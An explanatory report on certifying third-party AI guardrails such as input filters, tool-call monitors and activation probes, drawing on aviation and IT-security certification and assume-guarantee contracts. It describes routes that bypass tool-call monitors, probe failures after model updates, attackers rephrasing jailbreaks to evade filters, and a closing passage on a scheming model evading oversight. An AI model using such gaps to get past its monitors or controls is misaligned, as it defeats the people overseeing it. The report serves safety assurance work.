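# Certifying third-party safety components for AI systems

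## What add-on safety components are and what certifying one means

An add-on safety component is a classifier, monitor or filter that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block or flag what it finds. It comes from someone other than the system's builder. Vendors sell them as guardrails, guard models or AI firewalls. NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, calls them AI protection systems and defines them by their position outside the model, application or agent they protect. The host system is everything around the component: the AI model, the written instructions that steer it, its tools and data sources, its users and any other safeguards. The model is usually a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. Because the component and its host have different makers and change on different schedules, buyers would like someone to certify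 the component by itself, but such a certificate is hard to interpret for the same reason.

A fictional bank has a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about fees, cards and mortgages. The assistant looks up passages in the bank's documents and can call two tools, one that shows an account balance and one that opens a service ticket. The bank's risk committee tested and approved it without any add-ons. The bank then buys an input filter, an output filter and a tool-call monitor from vendor A. Some months later it moves the assistant to a newer model and gives it more tools, including one that sends payments. Then vendor B offers a rival package, and the bank considers switching. The assistant is an ordinary one. Red Hat's *F5 AI Guardrails quickstart answering hard questions* describes a ready-made chat program that searches documents in the same way, with an inspection layer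 from the security company F5. Red Hat says a conventional web firewall cannot detect, for example, unsolicited investment advice in a jurisdiction that prohibits it.

### Kinds of component

Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) counts any function that returns a yes or a no about a text as a guardrail, even a check on whether the text is longer than 100 characters. Products differ mainly in where they sit. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for an open-source toolkit, lists five positions: before the model, in the retrieval of documents, across the whole conversation, around tool calls, and after the model. The positions before and after the model are the most common.

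An input filter checks the customer's message before the model receives it. It can stop a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get a model past its safeguards. Blocking a message early also saves the cost of running the model, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. An output filter checks the reply before the customer receives it, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. It slows the reply somewhat, since the host may have to hold back text until the check finishes. Some designs combine the two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" built by Anthropic that judges each stretch of a reply together with the question behind it, because a reply in coded language can look harmless alone.

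A retrieval filter checks the documents that the host fetches and adds to the model's input. It screens for problems such as prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants so that the model treats it as an instruction.

A tool-call monitor checks actions. When the bank's assistant requests a payment, the monitor receives the tool's name, the payee and the amount, and allows or refuses the call. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses the example of a command that deletes every file on a machine to show how this differs from moderating text. A text moderator's verdict on the command depends on the surrounding words, but the deletion is irreversible regardless of them.

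A monitor is also limited to checking the calls that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and worked out which of them eight different designs cover. A plain gateway, a checkpoint on the network between the agent and its tools, unconditionally covers only one route, the tool request that travels through it. It misses tools that the agent starts as local programs and connections that the agent opens directly. Five routes escape every design except one placed in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because the experiments tested only four of the 15 routes, much of this coverage assessment rests on analysis of the designs.

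Other monitors examine what happens inside the model before it replies. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, and a reasoning monitor classifies that text. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, scores them separately on the prompt, the reasoning and the final response. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier whose input is not text but the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models to detect misuse.

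A probe costs little to run, but it works with only one model. A text filter can check messages to any model, and F5 sells its product as "model-agnostic", according to Help Net Security's *F5 targets AI runtime risk with new guardrails and adversarial testing tools* (2026). A bank that reaches its model only through a provider's interface usually can't get the activations a probe needs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, accordingly treats compatibility with closed models as a separate property of each defence.

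Even a buyer with full access has to watch for model updates. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that probes mostly survive quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, but that fine-tuning, a further round of training, often makes them unreliable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that AUROC fell by roughly 8 to 10 points on one small model after light refusal training. AUROC measures how well a classifier's scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones, where 100 points is perfect and 50 is chance.

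The guard models that Artificial Analysis compared include several with downloadable weights: Meta's Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The last three take a written policy from the buyer at run time, so a test result for any of them applies to the combination of model and policy tested.

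Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory last updated in November 2026, lists 17 products, 12 of which are commercial or cloud services. These 12 include Akamai's Firewall for AI, Google Cloud's Model Armor, Check Point's AI Guardrails (formerly Lakera Guard) and F5's AI Guardrails (formerly CalypsoAI). Fastly (2026) announced an AI Firewall in September. Palo Alto Networks added a monitor in October 2026 that inspects traffic to and from tools, according to Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*. Suppliers get acquired, and some stop maintaining their products. The maintainers of LLM Guard, an open-source scanner, archived it in July 2026. A bank that builds on any of these products should expect to replace it eventually.

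### From a score to a block

Most classifiers produce a score, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard model whose first output word must be "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability the model assigns to "unsafe". If s(x) is the score of message x and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1, the filter blocks x when s(x) ≥ τ. A probe works the same way, but its score comes from activations. Some guard models return only a label, so the buyer has no threshold to adjust.

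A filter can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, which much of the literature, including *TRACE*, calls the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. Suppose vendor A runs its input filter on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages and tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful messages let through | Miss rate | Harmless messages blocked | False-positive rate |
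|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 of 100 | 6% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12 of 100 | 12% | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 30 of 100 | 30% | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |

The filter is the same in every row, so a miss rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

People choose the threshold in several ways. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two. One maximises the sum of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases allowed, which in the table is slightly higher at 0.5. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that nothing harmful in the test set gets through, though this doesn't guarantee the same result on other data. Cunningham and colleagues started from the opposite error, blocking harmless content, and calibrated their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chat conversations.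 Kramár and colleagues tried using two thresholds at once. Their probe decided alone when its score was very low or very high, and passed the cases in between to a language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used the language model for less than a tenth of the traffic.

Estimating how many people a filter's error rates will affect requires the host's traffic figures. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 20 are harmful. That is one in 500, compared with one in 11 in vendor A's test set. With the threshold at 0.5, two or three harmful messages get through and the filter blocks about 300 harmless ones, so about 94 of every 100 blocks affect customers who did nothing wrong. At 0.8, the filter blocks only about 50 harmless messages, but six harmful ones get through. The bank can't determine from a data sheet which of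 these outcomes it should prefer.

A fixed threshold also does not keep the false-positive rate fixed. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of activation probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a publicly released update without changing the probes or thresholds. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At the bank's volume, that would mean about 1,500 wrongly flagged messages a day instead of 100. AUROC, which measures only ranking, changed by less than one point out of 100, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the study's first phase, but in only two of nine in its second.

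### Testing, qualification, certification and approval

Testing means running a component on a set of cases and counting the errors. Artificial Analysis compared components this way, using 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It worked in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models were among those tested, though it describes the analysis as independent. The test included prompts but no assistant replies, so a bank looking for an output filter would learn little from it.

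Qualification starts from a requirement, such as "The filter lets through at most 10% of requests for another customer's data and blocks at most 1% of ordinary questions." Qualifying the filter means showing, by tests and analysis, that it meets the requirement under stated conditions. These include the conditions of use, which are the assumptions about the host under which the results are supposed to hold. A high rank in a product comparison does not qualify the filter, because no one has specified how well it must perform.

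Certification is a formal statement by a body other than the maker that someone carried out the qualification and the component passed. Vendor A's own data sheet is therefore not a certificate, however careful the work behind it. Artificial Analysis finds no common standard for evaluating guard models, though test schemes have begun to appear, including one from NSS Labs in which vendors do not see all the test cases in advance. A certificate in this engineering sense does not necessarily settle any legal duty, since the EU's AI Act has its own definition of "safety component".

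When the bank approves the whole system, it decides to run this assistant for these customers with these tools. A component certificate can be one piece of evidence for that decision. The purchase also reopens the bank's earlier approval, because the committee never examined an assistant that turns some customers away and delays its replies. If the tool-call monitor crashes, the host must either stop all tool calls or let them all pass unchecked, and the bank has to decide which.

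### Testing a part with a stand-in for the whole

Safety depends on the whole system and the setting in which it is used. A suggestion to move one's savings into a single company's shares may be a fair illustration in a finance course but break the rules if the bank's assistant makes it. Vendor A can test its component with a stand-in for the host, such as a public dataset, a sample model, or a demonstration agent with a few tools. It cannot test the bank's assistant unless the bank gives it access.

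Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, faced the same problem with whole AI systems that government bodies buy from industry. They define assurance as establishing whether a system does what it is supposed to do and nothing it should not, complies with the deploying organisation's values, and suits the specific use and setting. A supplier can gather much of the evidence on the first point by itself, but the rest requires the customer's knowledge, so Powell and Oswald want the two to write the case together. Besides this technical obstacle there is a commercial one, since suppliers may be reluctant to share all the relevant information. The Alan Turing Institute's summary, published under the same title, lists this among the framework's limits.

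How much the stand-in matters is debatable. Cunningham and colleagues compared two sets of classifiers that guarded different Claude models. They judged that the difference in models hardly affected the comparison, because an earlier study had found that the robustness of the whole system depended mainly on the robustness of the classifiers. If that held generally, a vendor's results would carry over to new hosts with little loss. But the comparison covered only one company's models and one family of harms, those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

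*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that guard models changed some of their verdicts when retrieved documents accompanied the text under review. Harmless encyclopedia passages made "safe" verdicts more likely, so the models missed some unsafe requests. These filters work on text alone and would fit any model, so "model-agnostic" describes how a product connects, not how well it performs. The bank's assistant routinely retrieves documents. If vendor A measured its filter's miss rate on messages alone, and the bank sends the filter each message with the documents attached, the filter may miss more unsafe requests than the measured rate suggests.

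The tool-call monitor is even more vulnerable to differences between the test system and the bank's. If the bank later installs a payment tool as a local program on the assistant's own server, calls to that tool would never cross a network gateway, and the monitor could pass every test in vendor A's demonstration agent without checking a single payment at the bank. Vendor B's figures will come from a different stand-in for the bank's assistant, with a different mix of messages and a different threshold, so equally good filters could have a miss rate of 5% in B's tests and 12% in A's.

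## How aviation and IT security approve a part separately from its installation

A company that makes aircraft radios is in much the same position as vendor A. It tests each design on a bench because it can't try the radio in every aircraft that may carry it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore splits the work between the maker, who shows that the radio meets a standard, and the installer, who shows that the aircraft is still safe with the radio on board. Government-backed schemes for IT security products divide the work similarly, as do safety standards for road vehicles, railways and industrial plant.

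### The article and its installation

A Technical Standard Order (TSO) is a minimum performance standard for one type of article, such as autopilots or electronic flight displays. A manufacturer whose article meets the standard can obtain a TSO authorization, which approves the article's design and production but not its installation. The FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* states that the article meets a minimum requirement "independent of the article's intended installation on an aircraft".

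The installer needs a second approval, for the aircraft. In a new aircraft, this comes with the type certificate, by which the FAA approves the whole design. If someone other than the original certificate holder later makes a major change to the design, they need a supplemental type certificate. Some smaller jobs go through a field approval instead, according to Sassofia (2018), an aviation training company. The bank's purchase is most like a change that needs a supplemental certificate, because its risk committee approved the assistant before it had a filter. The applicant has to show that the modified aircraft meets the rules, since even a radio that works perfectly may draw too much current or interfere with another instrument.

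The maker's evidence counts towards the installation approval. Under the FAA's *Installation of TSOA Articles and LODA Appliances* (2011), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, data approved with the article needs no further evaluation where it matches the aircraft's requirements. The match may be partial because the TSO was written for a type of article rather than a particular aircraft. An article may also have functions that its TSO doesn't cover. Its software and environmental test data can sometimes support those functions too, but the installer must have the remaining evidence for them evaluated. The same would apply to the bank if a scheme certified vendor A's filter for detecting prompt injection and the bank also wanted to use it to remove account numbers.

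The installer must also check updates. A manufacturer may make minor changes under its existing authorization, sometimes marked only by a new software version or part-number suffix. The holder of the aircraft approval must determine whether each change affects compliance, and the FAA recommends keeping a list of the versions already shown to be acceptable. A bank that buys its filter as a cloud service could keep such a list only if the vendor told it about every new version.

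### Reusing approval for software

Software complicates this split because the same operating system or library may run in many different pieces of equipment. Before 2004, a developer could either resubmit its data and repeat the work for each system, or trace the data to an earlier approval and justify reusing it. The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-148, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), set out how one company could pass accepted data to another. An FAA engineer called this "a first in avionics" in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005), which also reported that the industry was still weighing the costs against uncertain benefits. The FAA still lists the circular as active.

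The credit that carries over is for meeting the objectives of DO-178B, a standard for planning, writing and verifying airborne software that DO-178C has since succeeded. For each objective, the developer claims full, partial or no credit, states its assumptions, and lists the work left for the integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system. If the integrator has anything left to do for an objective, the credit is partial, even if the developer has specified every remaining step. If an assumption fails, for instance because the integrator uses a different compiler, the credit for that objective no longer applies.

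Vendor A could describe its input filter in the same format:

| Requirement | Credit claimed | Assumption | Work left for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a fixed list of known jailbreak prompts | Full | Same filter version, threshold and text format | None, once it has confirmed the assumption |
| Lets through at most 10% of requests for another customer's data | Partial | Messages arrive without retrieved documents | Test with its own documents and customers' messages |
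| Checks every message before the model receives it | None | None | Test its own message routing |

The first row is the easiest to certify and the least useful to the bank. AC 20-148 shows the same tendency. The FAA doesn't expect a reusable component to meet every objective. Its examples of what the developer typically can't settle include timing, memory use, integration with other software, protection between components, and ground and flight tests. Most of these concern how the component behaves when it shares a machine with something else.

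The FAA writes an acceptance letter for a component only after it has approved a product that contains the component, and it must emphasise in the letter that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. The next integrator must still confirm the assumptions, investigate problems reported in service and assess the component in its own system. The developer supplies an analysis of how the component could harm its surroundings and a list of known unresolved problems. If the developer wants to keep source code from its customers, it can place the code in escrow, provided the authorities can inspect it. Escrow partly addresses suppliers' reluctance to share information, the commercial obstacle that Powell and Oswald raised.

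If the component changes at all, the letter can't be used for the new version. The parties then carry out a change impact analysis to determine what the change affects and which tests need repeating. The FAA's warning signs include a change that leaves less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time to spare. An integrator that alters the component without the developer's help takes over responsibility for meeting the objectives.

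### Several functions on one computer

In older aircraft, each avionics function had its own hardware. Integrated modular avionics runs several functions on a shared computer, so a fault in one program could in principle disturb another. DO-297, an industry guidance document from 2005, divides the approval of such a system into stages: first the platform's modules, then the applications that run on the platform, then the complete avionics system, and finally its integration into the aircraft.

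Under the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), applicants can reuse previously accepted data for modules and applications but not for the system or the installation. To reuse software data, they also need the same target hardware and the same operational use. A processor from the same family doesn't automatically count as the same hardware. If the hardware differs, the applicant has to show compliance with all the objectives and explain how. The rules for environmental tests are a little more flexible. Vibration, for example, differs between helicopters and aeroplanes, so the integrator compares the old test conditions with the new ones and either justifies each difference or repeats that part of the test.

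The hardware rule is worth taking seriously because Shire and Kim saw false positives jump after some model updates. A model update is at least as large a change as a new processor from the same family.

DO-297 also calls a system "composable" if integrating a new application does not invalidate any verified requirement of the applications already there. According to the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft successor to the 2013 circular, composability depends largely on robust partitioning, which keeps one application from corrupting another's data or taking its share of the computer's resources. If the platform provides this partitioning, the applicant can test applications independently and combine the results. The amount of credit depends on how much the supplier has already integrated. Authorization of a bare platform counts only towards the module stage, while a finished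 article that allows no further applications can earn credit for the first three stages. The FAA still holds the applicant responsible for proper integration and does not treat the authorization as proof that the article suits the system.

### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Common Criteria, an international standard published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main general scheme for evaluating IT security products. Like a TSO, a protection profile sets out requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall, without reference to any maker's design. The vendor writes a security target for its own product, and this target can claim conformance to a profile. Both documents list the threats considered, which a TSO does not, and the assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as trustworthy administrators or a locked room. An independent laboratory evaluates the product against the security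 target, and a national body issues the certificate.

The standard also has a composition class, ACO, for a product that relies on another, such as a database running on an operating system. In this example, the operating system is the base component and the database is the dependent component. Each has its own evaluation, and the composition evaluation then covers how the two interact. The vendor describes which services the database relies on, and the evaluator checks whether the operating system's evaluation covered those services rigorously enough. The evaluator then tests the interfaces as the database uses them and looks for vulnerabilities that the combination creates or that the earlier evaluations left open.

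This exposes a gap that an aggregate score would hide. The operating system may hold a certificate, but if its evaluation left out a service that the database needs, the certificate gives no assurance about that service. In the bank's case, the assistant relies on the filter's verdicts, and the filter relies on the assistant's software to send it every message in the right format and to act on the answer. A composition evaluation would have to examine both dependencies.

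FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys. The US and Canadian governments jointly run the programme that validates modules against it. Each certificate covers named versions of a module and, for software, lists the operating environments in which the laboratory tested it. A security policy published with the certificate explains how to configure the module to run in its approved mode. Under set conditions, a vendor or user may move validated software to an environment that isn't on the list, but the programme then gives no assurance that the module works correctly there, even if the code is the same.

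### When can a component stand alone?

In *Modular Certification* (2002), a report for NASA, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, examined why aviation had no established way to certify software components by themselves. Aircraft were certified as a whole. A certifier has to know how a component's failure would affect the aircraft, and how the component would behave if something around it failed. Tests of a working component in normal conditions don't show either.

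Rushby started from a method in which each component guarantees certain behaviour, provided that its surroundings meet stated assumptions. He extended it to cover failures by adding two requirements. First, the system must be partitioned so that components affect one another only through known interfaces. Otherwise a failed component could affect its neighbours in any way, and the stated assumptions could not cover every possibility. Second, the assumptions and guarantees must cover abnormal as well as normal conditions, so that the rest of the system can rely on specified behaviour after a failure.

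Rushby required three things to be shown about a component. First, it must perform its function safely under every combination of faults it is supposed to withstand. Second, under those same conditions, it must always meet at least one of its guarantees, normal or abnormal. Third, a fault in the component must not set off a chain of failures in its neighbours, a condition Rushby called controlled failure.

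The bank's tool-call monitor might normally guarantee that it refuses payments to anyone not on an approved list. Its abnormal guarantee might be that it refuses all payments within one second of losing contact with the list. If the assistant then retried each refused payment hundreds of times and overloaded the ticket system, the monitor would have kept its guarantee, but the failure would not be controlled. Vendor A can verify the refusals on its own, but dealing with the retries requires either a test with the bank's software or a firm assumption about how that software handles refusals.

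### Does the comparison hold for AI filters?

All these schemes rely on a fixed specification, and the word "harmful" does not provide one. An encryption algorithm has a correct output for a given key and input, so a laboratory can check the module's output against it. But two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a bank's reply to a customer counts as investment advice, and the bank may change its policy next month. A written policy reduces the disagreement, but what remains affects the test set's labels and therefore the filter's measured error rate.

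The filter takes text and returns a verdict, which is as simple an interface as any in avionics, but the range of texts it can receive is unbounded. An avionics engineer can test a temperature input at and beyond its limits, but no one can list the limits of English, let alone of English mixed with code, misspellings and other languages. Nothing like robust partitioning separates the parts of a passage of text either. Even harmless retrieved documents can change a guard model's verdict, so a component that adds documents to the filter's input can invalidate the filter's earlier test results.

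Similarly, Vendor A can fully document only some of the filter's failure modes. It can describe what happens when the filter crashes, times out or receives a message that is too long, and the bank can design for each case. But when the filter labels a harmful message "safe" with high confidence, the host gets no sign that anything has failed. Vendor A can report how often this happened on a test set, but not the conditions that cause it.

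Aviation does not base approval on test results alone, because testing can't establish the reliability it requires. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, if a system runs for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about one half. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support the failure rate required for the most serious aircraft faults, one in a billion hours. Engineers address this by understanding the design almost completely and documenting why it should work. With that prior confidence, the same failure-free test supports a forecast roughly ten times as long. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, where training produces behaviour that no one specified step by step.

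But the bank does not need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours. It may want a filter that misses at most 10% of a certain kind of request, and a few hundred well-chosen test cases can provide useful evidence of that. So the lack of classical evidence does not rule out a component certificate for a modest claim, but the claim then depends mainly on how closely the test cases resemble the requests the filter will receive.

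Attackers undermine that resemblance because they can vary a prompt until it gets past the bank's filter, whereas weather does not adapt to gaps in an aircraft's certification. With a miss rate of 12%, if each attempt had an independent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 72% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better, while ten near-copies of a prompt that the filter recognises may all fail.

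IT security certifiers have dealt with attackers for decades. Common Criteria evaluators search for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them. They rate the difficulty of an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs. They can then make the limited claim that the tested version withstood attackers up to a stated level. An AI filter could carry a similar claim, and the bank would learn more from it than from a miss rate on a public dataset.

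The reply is less convincing about what happens after an attack succeeds. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec and colleagues showed that a widely used library generated weak encryption keys. The library was part of chips certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3, and evaluators had missed the flaw for years. But once the researchers found it, they could describe which keys were weak, test for them, and recommend replacements. A vendor that retrains its filter on a successful jailbreak has no comparable way to show that the next rewording will fail, and the retraining may make the filter misclassify messages it used to handle correctly.

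Intrusion prevention systems, which block suspicious network traffic, resemble AI filters more closely than encryption does, because they also face open-ended input from people trying to evade them. The US protection profile module for these systems lists attacks that a product must be able to detect, including the oversized "ping of death" packet, but sets no maximum miss rate for attacks not on the list. The scheme thus certifies that a product has certain defined capabilities and leaves its performance against new attacks to other kinds of testing. A certificate for vendor A's filter could sensibly have the same scope.

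Layered guards can also reduce what the certificate has to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby propose backing up a guard that uses machine learning with successively simpler guards, down to ones that engineers can build and verify by conventional methods. The bank could back up its language-based monitor with a fixed rule that refuses any payment above £500 to a new payee. That rule has a stable specification, few inputs and few ways to fail, so its maker could claim full credit for the rule's logic. The bank would still have to show that every payment passes through the rule.

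## Writing down what the component promises and what it assumes

The £500 payment rule assumes that the bank sends it every payment request, with the correct amount and an up-to-date list of known payees. It guarantees that it will refuse every payment above £500 to anyone who isn't on the list. Engineers call such a pair of assumption and guarantee an assume-guarantee contract or a component contract. Rushby also started from such a pair. Vendor A's input filter needs a contract too, although no vendor can honestly guarantee that a language filter will handle every case.

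### Assumptions and guarantees

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, define a contract as a pair (A, G). Both are sets of runs, where a run is one complete record of what goes into and comes out of the component. A contains the runs in which the surroundings behave as assumed, and G contains the runs in which the component behaves as guaranteed. If M is the set of runs the component can produce, the component satisfies the contract when

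M ∩ A ⊆ G

so that every possible run that meets the assumptions also meets the guarantee.

The guarantee covers only runs in which the assumptions hold. If the bank sends the payment rule an old list that still includes a known fraudster, the rule may approve a £50,000 payment to him, and the vendor will still have kept the contract. Each assumption therefore moves work from the vendor to the buyer, and a vendor can make almost any guarantee true by assuming enough. For example, a promise to block 99% of attacks "that resemble our test set" commits the vendor to very little, because it doesn't cover any other attacks.

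It isn't always obvious what belongs in A. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which applies contracts to agents' tool calls, gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within the authorized limit. A customer's refund request belongs in the guarantee, as a trigger, because it requires the agent to do something. For the bank's filter, "the message is in English" can be an assumption because the bank can check it with ordinary software, but "the message is an attack" can't be, because the bank is buying the filter to find that out.

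Under Delahaye and Caillaud's rule for combining contracts, the combined system must meet both components' guarantees, and one component's guarantee can satisfy the other's assumption. For example, if the assistant's software guarantees that it passes on customers' messages unaltered, the filter's contract can rely on that. The bank has to deal with any assumption that no component satisfies. The same theory also allows one contract to replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, which will matter when vendor B makes its offer.

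### From every message to most messages

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) starts from a contract in which the guarantees G must hold for every input that meets the assumptions A. No one can prove this for a realistic machine-learning system, so Burton requires only that, when A holds, G holds with at least an agreed probability, called the acceptance criterion.

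A filter needs two such conditions, one for each kind of error. With s(x) as the score of message x and τ as the threshold, vendor A would guarantee that

Pr(s(x) < τ | x belongs to threat class k, and A holds) ≤ mₖ

Pr(s(x) ≥ τ | x is harmless, and A holds) ≤ f

Here mₖ is the maximum miss rate the vendor promises for threat class k, such as requests for another customer's data, and f is the maximum false-positive rate. A lists the permitted languages, message lengths and text format.

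The contract also needs a confidence level, because the vendor has tested only a sample. In the earlier example, vendor A's filter missed 12 of 100 harmful messages at a threshold of 0.5. If those 100 were a random sample of the harmful messages that matter, vendor A can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 19%. So the contract should state 19%, even if the data sheet lists 12%. By the same calculation, the measured false-positive rate of 3% gives an upper limit of about 4%.

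The threat classes need as much care as the numbers. Burton's example is a requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road". Before anyone can test this requirement, someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. A filter that blocks "requests for another customer's data" raises similar questions, such as whether a customer's question about a joint account counts as such a request.

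A probability also depends on which messages the filter will receive. Delahaye and Caillaud attach the distribution of inputs to the contract, not to the component. A buyer can then specify how the inputs will vary and ask for a component that meets its guarantee in 90% of runs. Burton warns that no one can fully characterize the real distribution in a complex setting, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. Attackers can also shift the distribution by changing their messages after reading the contract. Vendor A's 19% therefore applies to messages collected the same way as its test set, and the bank needs to know how Vendor A collected that set.

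*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes building safeguards for AI agents from a chain of such contracts, in which each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The probability for the whole chain is a product of conditional probabilities. If the bank's software delivers 99% of harmful messages in the agreed format and the filter catches 90% of those, the system catches at least 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%, of all harmful messages.

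The calculation is valid only if both percentages describe the bank's harmful messages. If the bank's software cuts off long messages, it may damage 1% of ordinary traffic but a much larger share of jailbreaks, many of which are long. Delahaye and Caillaud's multiplication rule doesn't apply here because it requires that neither component control an input that the other's contract treats as random, and the bank's software prepares the text that the filter receives. Bensalem and colleagues, who argue for a design and sketch it, list two related open problems: estimating the probabilities from data that aren't independent samples, and keeping the contracts useful as conditions drift.

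### A guarantee for each situation

A single miss rate can also hide large differences between kinds of input. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) gives a machine-learning component a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain at night or clear weather by day. Testers count the successes and failures in each situation. With the default settings, the estimated success rate is (successes + 1) / (cases + 2), as if the testers had seen one extra success and one extra failure. The uncertainty is 2 / (cases + 2), which falls towards zero as cases accumulate.

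They applied the method to an object detector and a large set of driving images. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a success rate of 65%, and did equally well in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22. The method estimates a 25% success rate for those conditions, with an uncertainty of 0.083, compared with 0.0005 in clear daylight. The test images contained just one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The estimated success rate there is 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the detector needs more testing before anyone relies on it in those conditions.

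If the contract gives a separate miss rate for each situation, a buyer can calculate the overall rate for its own mix of situations. Suppose vendor A's filter misses 8% of harmful messages in English and 30% in Polish, and 5% of the harmful messages in its test set are Polish. The overall miss rate on the test set is 9.1%. If 40% of the harmful messages at the bank are Polish, the same filter will miss 16.8% of them, which the bank can calculate only if it has both rates. An attacker who discovers the weakness can send every message in Polish, so the bank should plan for a 30% miss rate.

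This approach requires a much larger test. Four languages, three message lengths and eight threat classes, each with or without retrieved documents, make 192 situations. A test set of 1,000 harmful messages would contain about five for each. Herd and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy. They also assume a constant failure rate within each situation, and they acknowledge that the overall guarantee does not account for new or adversarial conditions that no one included. An unfamiliar jailbreak is one such condition. They describe how a detector's guarantee could support the assumptions of a planning component, but they tested only one component and left composition to future work.

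### Documents that carry the assumptions

Suppliers of industrial, automotive and railway equipment already have to write down their assumptions for customers. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses the term "compliant item" for a part supplied with a claim of conformity. The supplier provides a safety manual that identifies the exact version of the part and describes its functions, known failure modes and limits on use. The manual may also specify how often the operator must test the part. An operator who skips those tests can no longer rely on the stated failure rate.

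ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines a Safety Element out of Context as a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier assumes the safety requirements that a carmaker would probably set, designs the part to meet them, and documents both the requirements and its assumptions about the rest of the car. The carmaker later compares these with the real vehicle. If they don't match, someone must change the part or the car, or show that the difference is harmless. Vendor A is in the supplier's position because it has to imagine a typical chat assistant before it can test a filter for one.

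The railway signalling standard EN 50129 requires a product's safety case to list safety-related application conditions, which are duties for whoever installs, operates or maintains the product. Those responsible for the larger system must show in its safety case how they meet each condition, or pass it on to someone else. If vendor A's filter depended on staff reviewing flagged messages each day, the bank's IT department could pass that duty to customer services, but it couldn't leave the condition out of the safety case.

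### The RobotCorp trial

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) explored what happens when a customer has no such document. They used a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wanted a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its robot software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played safety experts and decision-makers and considered whether RobotCorp could use an existing safety case from Google DeepMind as a component case, the way a carmaker uses a supplier's documents.

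DeepMind's case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both strong stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's case, mainly because its claim was about use inside Google. The argument assumed that Google's oversight would stop any model that was not very stealthy. A customer who buys the model does not get Google's reviewers, monitoring systems and access controls. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the case, which DeepMind presented as being about the model's inability, was really about control.

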